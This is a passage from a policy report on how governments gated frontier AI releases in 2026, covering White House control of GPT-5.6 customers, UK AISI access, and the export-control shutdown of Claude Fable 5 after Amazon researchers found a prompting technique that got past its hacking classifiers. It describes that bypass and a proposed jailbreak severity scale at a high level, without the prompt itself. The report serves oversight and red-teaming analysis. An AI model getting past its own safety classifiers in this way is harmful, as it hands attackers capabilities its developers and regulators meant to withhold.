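Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI's announcement says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it sent a list. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information that McNeal (2026) quotes in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In public he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times reported in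 *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Officials probably did approve the customers, since Altman was well placed to know how the arrangement worked and gave much the same account in private and in public.

When a developer offers a model only to selected customers, an official who can remove customers from the list controls part of the release, or all of it if the official can remove every customer. The official needs no legal authority over the model as long as the developer has agreed not to add anyone without consent. The June arrangement gave the government more control than the written order did, and based that control on a less definite test.

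| Element of the gate | The order of 2 June | GPT-5.6 later that month |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A classified benchmark of hacking ability | Previews and further testing by a method nobody has published |
| Threshold | A classified level that makes a model "covered" | "Mythos-like" ability, according to one unnamed source |
| Decision-holder | The developer, which chooses partners together with the government | OpenAI, with officials approving each customer on Altman's account |
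| Default rule | None stated | Access stays limited during further testing |
| Legal force | Voluntary | A request |

The most important question here is whether a company can sell a product while the government is undecided. Normally it can, but during the preview the government's indecision kept GPT-5.6 from most customers, and only an approved group had access. OpenAI expected to release the model widely within weeks, and it reported that officials supported this unless the additional testing raised concerns.

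The change partly fits Koops's definition of function creep. Officials first previewed the model to learn what it could do, and within a month they were approving its users, without a public decision to make that change. The fit is only partial because the change was hardly imperceptible, as OpenAI objected to it on the day of the launch. The practice continued after the launch. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

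### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had accepted the June limits as a stopgap while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models. The administration finished that process, the framework that the order had called for, at the start of August. An official confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and mentioned a meeting with companies the next day, but did not describe the framework's contents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as voluntary assessments of offensive cyber ability. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the text was still not public, and it appears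 to have remained unpublished in early December.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on those tasks, and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. Those reasons do not apply to the procedure, because an attacker would learn very little from the length of the review, the grounds for rejecting a partner or the consequences of missing the deadline. Unless these rules are published, an outsider who sees a late launch cannot tell whether the model did badly, the reviewers were slow or the company had its own reasons to wait. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the finished framework kept the customer-by-customer approval that OpenAI had objected to.

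### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Officials in Washington also sought a say over who could test American models. The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 to study what advanced models can do and to develop and test ways to reduce their risks. Developers give it access to their models before deployment under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express explains in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

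In late August 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access, the first time it had excluded UK AISI from pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States.

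A possible explanation emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official who defended the request, saying that these were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

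It is less certain whether the request caused Anthropic's refusal. In *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, LBC states that it did, while Mint writes only that Anthropic "appears" to have complied. Anthropic has not publicly given a reason, and the press reported the refusal weeks before learning of the request. The official's claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with the testing of Astra, unless American reviewers had finished reviewing it before the British began testing.

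The request did not stop the companies from launching new products. ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The immediate effect was on the institute, which needs early access to find problems while developers can still fix them. Because the institute has no legal powers, its influence depends entirely on that access, which the White House could threaten by speaking to two companies.

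The White House reversed its position in October, and on the 12th Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit described the earlier American policy as a requirement for White House approval, although Politico had reported a request. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement does not establish that the institute received the disputed models. He said he was very confident about future access but added that a country relying on "someone else's technology" must be realistic about how permanent any outcome is. The arrangement had changed twice in about six weeks without a new law in either country.

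### CAISI stops publishing

While the White House was taking more control over access, its civilian testers were losing their public role. In April 2026 the White House asked the head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute then became acting director.

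In June, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing while agencies put the new order into effect. The centre kept testing models for the government. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

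In October CNA relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the shift began before Trump signed the order. The informal reporting that the Associated Press described in November continued that shift, though its account relies on two unnamed former officials.

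Critics read these events as politicisation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The early removal of a director who had worked at Anthropic supports the suspicion that politics affected the centre's leadership, but no published account shows officials changing one of its findings.

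The more favourable reading is that testers who work beside decision-makers have more influence than testers who publish reports that anyone can ignore. The White House official in CNA's account blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which is plausible because several offices in the administration were competing over the same work. Both readings may be right, because a testing unit can gain influence over decisions while losing the independence that made its findings credible. CAISI's published assessments let outsiders compare its findings with what the government did about a model, but since June they have had to rely on the government's own account of what its testers found.

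### Why companies comply

Officials have ways to pressure AI companies, and the companies know it. In June, the same month it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the government showed through its order to Anthropic that it could compel restrictions on a model. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. That dispute was about military use of Anthropic's models, so it is evidence that the government will penalise an AI company, but not that it will do so for refusing tests.

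OpenAI said it complied because it considered the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The company evidently expected that refusing would delay broader availability more than cooperating would. Fear of receiving an order like Anthropic's may have contributed, but it cannot fully explain OpenAI's compliance, because the company had begun working with officials on the release before that order took effect, according to Axios' source.

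Lawyers and analysts predict other consequences of refusing. Levi and colleagues note that the June order sets no penalties but warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may prove "closer to de facto mandatory", because refusing could damage a company's reputation and bring scrutiny on national security grounds. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. These predictions are reasonable, but nobody has publicly identified a developer that declined the tests and then lost a contract.

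Companies may also comply because they agree. Anthropic itself judged Mythos too dangerous for wide release, and Altman welcomed testing but objected to officials choosing his customers. Compliance alone is therefore poor evidence of coercion. The June preview is stronger evidence because OpenAI accepted a restriction that it publicly opposed.

This informal permission can be harder for a developer to deal with than a licence. A licensing office normally has published criteria and a deadline, and gives reasons that the applicant can challenge. OpenAI had none of these in June. The government's position is also insecure, because a request can influence only companies that want something from Washington or fear what it might do. American developers also compete with increasingly capable open models from China, whose makers have much less reason to wait for the NSA. Representative Josh Gottheimer,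 who introduced a bill in November to make reviews compulsory, argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

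## An emergency order based on a test finding: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide after an order from the US Commerce Department. Researchers at Amazon had found that users could bypass some of the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. The executive order of 2 June gave officials no power to stop a release, so the department used export law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

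### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help. Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

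Amazon's researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past the classifiers, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

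The two sides describe the following hours differently. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* relays a Politico report that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

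Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use it.

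### How a rule about foreigners stopped service to everyone

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office within the Commerce Department, uses such letters to tell a single company, in private, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to restrict trade with particular buyers. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering all foreign persons worldwide.

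The order relied on two legal provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

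Export law also treats some transfers within the United States as exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. To comply, Anthropic would have had to determine the status of each user, and it said it had no reliable way to do that in real time. It would also have had to cut off its own foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Many business customers had built Anthropic's models into their own software, where a foreign employee might use Fable 5 without logging in to it. Anthropic chose to switch off both models for everyone.

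Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably is not. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS held in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not release it, and three of its published opinions treat remote software use as outside export controls. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under these controls, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

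The government could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that access might gradually give away the technology, because foreign laboratories could train copies of a model on its answers (distillation). The Harvard essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still exempts that version. Second, the government could argue that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they help someone build hacking tools. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, suggested this possibility in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written the day before the letter became public, and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers, which weakens this defence. It is also hard to see how a rule about Chinese and Russian military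 intelligence justifies cutting off users in Canada.

No court has decided the question, so the department can use the same theory again. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### The evidence about the bypass

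The government did not publish the order. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, and that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials have not released a risk assessment, and CAISI has not published its tests of Fable 5. Public knowledge of Amazon's report comes mainly from Anthropic, people Anthropic showed it to, and anonymous officials.

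Anthropic gave its first account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order. The company wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws. It said it had found that other public models could discover the same flaws without any bypass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anyone who has Amazon's report could easily check these results, but nobody outside Anthropic has published a repetition of the tests.

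Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, gave Axios a similar assessment after Anthropic showed her the report. She thought the researchers had asked the questions that software defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She is a knowledgeable outsider, although Anthropic chose her.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, but the safeguards may still have failed. Anthropic later wrote that its classifiers block the automatic generation of exploits, so it seems Fable 5 should have withheld code demonstrating an exploit. The company calls the incident a borderline case, in which the bypass unlocked routine work that the classifiers block only as a precaution. Officials were more worried about what a better bypass might unlock. Anthropic responds that testers,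 including UK AISI, attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That is considerable evidence, but Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

To get the model back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier for the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. This figure also comes only from Anthropic, and it covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how the model would withstand a new one. The classifier causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how many more.

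When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is among the models that can find the same flaws, so a user who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help. Either the original finding was as trivial as Anthropic maintains, or the fix left part of the danger in place.

Anthropic's most important claim is that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards on the version that the government had ordered off the market. CAISI has not publicly confirmed or denied this, and Anthropic does not report how many attacks CAISI tried or when CAISI reached its view. Officials may have issued the order before CAISI had finished testing.

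### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and his former AI chief, gave the fullest account of the administration's side in a post on 13 June, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to reach Mythos's hacking abilities through the consumer model. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once the company had repaired the flaw. His account is partly second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

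Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials said that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order of 2 June, although the order's scheme was voluntary and did not yet exist. Anthropic replied that it had received explicit approval to release Fable 5, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

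The government may have wanted the restrictions before anyone found the bypass. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Officials had learned that Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a South Korean telecommunications firm that they suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when asked. Semafor reported that suspicion of Chinese access also contributed to the June order, but Anthropic said officials did not raise it when they discussed the bypass. If these reports are accurate, Amazon's finding mainly determined the timing of the government's action.

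Some commentators suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon's earlier quarrel with Anthropic. Sacks rejected the connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company. His approval does not show that he helped bring the order about.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He did not say what CAISI had found before Lutnick sent the letter. His testimony is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly of the safeguards. Publishing the evaluation would settle the matter.

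### A gate without a threshold

Amazon's finding served as the test, but the government had published no threshold for how serious a bypass must be before a model has to be withdrawn. Afterward, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The official did not regard other models as threats, because they did not exceed the standard Mythos had set. On that reasoning, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws hardly matters. The government was judging Fable 5 by the abilities its safeguards restricted, whereas Anthropic wanted it judged by what the bypass had actually released.

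The Commerce Secretary made the decision, and the tester, Amazon, was a private company with no authority over the release. An advantage of this separation is that Amazon could report a problem without having to decide what to do about it. But Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, and officials do not appear to have published any independent check of Amazon's work. A rival with a similar finding would have an interest in getting a competitor's product withdrawn. Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

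Until 12 June, Anthropic could sell the models unless someone stopped it. After that, foreigners could not use them until the government agreed. The department had used stop power on a product already on sale, then required prior approval for its return. In its letter, the department explained how to apply for a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobedience. It set no end date, and reports on the letter mention no route of appeal.

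The department also did not publish a test that Anthropic had to pass to get the models back. Officials told the company that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Lutnick wrote in his second letter that the department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and that suitable safeguards were now in place. He also gave as a reason that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain the phrase. He kept the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved organisations "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic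 to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments, some of which continue work it was already doing:

- It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
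- It will tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and send its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

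None of these gives officials a veto over a release. Lutnick's reference to "releases" might mean more than Anthropic's list does, but outsiders cannot tell because the government has not published an agreement. Even without a veto, a company that has just lost its best products for over two weeks will probably hesitate to release a model if the officials testing it object.

Anthropic also opened a programme through which researchers can report bypasses of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* finds it more transparent than usual, because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. However, the programme pays nothing and covers only hacking.

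### A scale for the next bypass

The June dispute was partly about how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no common measure. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (only informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a bypass on four questions and add up the scores.

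| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does the bypass take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: for how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single flaw | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
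| Discoverability: how easily can attackers obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for instance when nobody can repair the weakness soon, but may not lower it. If a bypass scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends at CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, and based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic proposed, even though it led to the shutdown of Anthropic's product. The reasoning behind the scale is sensible, because withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere protects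 nobody. But the baseline rises whenever any developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, so standards could slip across the industry without any single bypass appearing serious.

The scale is an early draft and does not tie any score to a government decision. Anthropic plans to use it to decide its own response and promises to start temporary countermeasures immediately for the most severe bypasses. If officials adopted the scale, they would still have to decide which level justifies withdrawing a model and who scores a bypass when the developer and the government disagree.

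### Speed against predictability

A government that waits for certainty may act too late. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, attackers could have been using it within hours, whereas an ordinary regulation takes months. Lutnick's letter arrived about a day after Jassy's call. A mistaken order was also relatively easy to undo, because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and the company could switch it on again. Anthropic had itself argued that Mythos's abilities were too dangerous for the public. In Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus says that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

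Yet a quick comparison with other models was possible even on the day of the order, since Anthropic reported one in its statement that evening. The bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Although the order was meant to prevent hacking, it left these organisations without one of their best defensive tools for two weeks.

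CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration under President George W. Bush. He welcomed the end of the controls but said the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". At Kessler's hearing, Democrats objected to governing by private letters to single companies, and a Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

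Urgency can excuse a letter without reasons on 12 June, but it is a much weaker excuse for lifting the controls 18 days later without publishing the evaluation, the terms of the settlement or a standard for the next case. Other developers still cannot tell which finding would make them lose a product, though they know it can happen. Kessler told the committee that companies which avoid the voluntary route in the executive order now understand that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

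## Laws that attach legal consequences to evaluations

Legislators can settle in advance most of the questions the Commerce Department left open in June 2026, including which models a rule covers, who tests them and what a developer may do when officials are slow. The European Union, China, California and New York have passed laws that settle some of these questions, and a bill in Congress would add a federal law.

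| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | China, generative AI services | American AI Security Act (proposed) | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | A public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Release or substantial modification of a "covered" model | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties on large companies |
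| Tester | Developer, and the Commission's AI Office if it chooses | Developer or a firm it hires, then officials | National Security Agency (NSA) | Developer |
| Decision-holder | Commission | Cyberspace Administration of China | NSA, through its recommendations | Developer |
| Default rule | The developer may sell the model | In practice, no launch until the filing is complete | The developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline | The developer may sell the model |
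| Remedy | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Orders to correct or suspend the service | Changes before release | Penalties for breaking disclosure rules or the developer's own framework |
| Appeal | Court of Justice of the EU | No special route in the generative AI rules | None in published accounts of the bill | The state has to prove its case in court |

### From classification to withdrawal in the European Union

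The EU AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into other firms' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 bases this classification on "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. But the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) has these capabilities. If Corvid's developer used three times that amount, Corvid falls under the strictest rules before anyone has evaluated it and found that it scores 62. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as technology changes.

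Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will, which may be in the middle of training. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but must substantiate the claim. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must then offer new reasons. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three months after its limited launch of GPT-5.6, so a successful request could come too late to matter commercially.

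Once a model has this classification, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer does not have to hire an outside tester, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

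A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign it agree not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks they find unacceptable, so release depends on the developer's own judgment of those risks. According to Schwab and colleagues, the code binds only its signatories, and signing it does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. Only officially published technical standards can create that presumption, and nobody has yet completed one for general-purpose models.

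Under Article 92, the AI Office can also test a model itself, either to check compliance when the documents it has obtained from the developer are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, whereas UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements for access.

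Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. It may also request that the developer restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. For these stronger measures, the article states only the general condition that a request must be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for measures to reduce a risk, but a developer cannot tell from the text which evaluation results would lead to its model's removal from the European market.

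The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case. Anthropic made promises to the US government in June for a similar purpose, but no published decision made them legally binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that neglects its testing duties or does not comply with a request under Article 93. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act (Recital 169). Under the EU treaties, bringing a case does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer contesting a withdrawal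 would normally have to comply while it waited or risk a fine.

These rules give the Commission only stop power, meaning it can restrict a model but the developer needs no permission to start selling it. The testing duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not use its power to restrict models until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced any restriction or fine for a general-purpose model. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against leading developers politically fragile. Four months without a public case is too short to prove him right, especially since the Act encourages the Commission to talk to developers before it requests anything.

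### High-risk systems need an assessment before sale

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A recruitment tool built on Corvid needs this assessment before it goes on sale, but Corvid itself does not.

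By default, the Act keeps a system off the market until it has been assessed, but for most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, the provider may carry out the assessment itself and sign a declaration that the system complies. Outside assessors are involved mainly in some biometric systems and in products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside certification. Schwab and colleagues note that some systems built on general-purpose models need something closer to government permission, because the AI Office performs the assessment before sale.

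The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in uses the Act lists as high-risk, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For systems built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because member states were late in appointing authorities and assessment bodies, and because the technical standards were missing.

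Those reasons show a practical weakness in requiring a check before sale. If no standard exists and too few assessors are available, a strict rule keeps both good and bad products off the market. The legislators avoided this by postponing the requirement. They had less reason to postpone the rules for general-purpose models, because those models need no permission before release and a shortage of officials would not delay them.

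National authorities enforce most of the Act, but only the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Orrick reports that the Omnibus expands the AI Office's role in enforcement.

### China requires a filing before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Officials have interpreted this phrase broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

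The written rules on timing come from older regulations on internet services. Under rules from 2018, a provider may do the security assessment itself or hire another firm, and must submit the report before launch. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require the separate filing within ten working days after the service starts. As written, neither regulation requires a licence.

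In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has turned the filing into prior approval. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, after the regulator cleared it. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models by asking them batches of questions. By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services as having completed the filing. A company whose service is built on a model that has already completed the filing can use a simpler registration with a local office.

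The Chinese process also has numerical pass marks. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 kinds of risk and requires the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

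Most of the listed risks concern content, including political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model could therefore pass every numerical test while being very good at finding software flaws, the ability of Mythos that most worried American officials. The provider knows in advance what scores its own test requires, but even if the model meets them, the regulator can ask further questions and delay the filing.

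If a provider breaks the rules, the authorities can issue a warning or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. The measures include no dedicated appeal process, so a provider has to use the general procedures for challenging Chinese officials. A company has an obvious reason to avoid those procedures if it needs the regulator's goodwill for its next model.

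### A proposed 30-day review by the NSA

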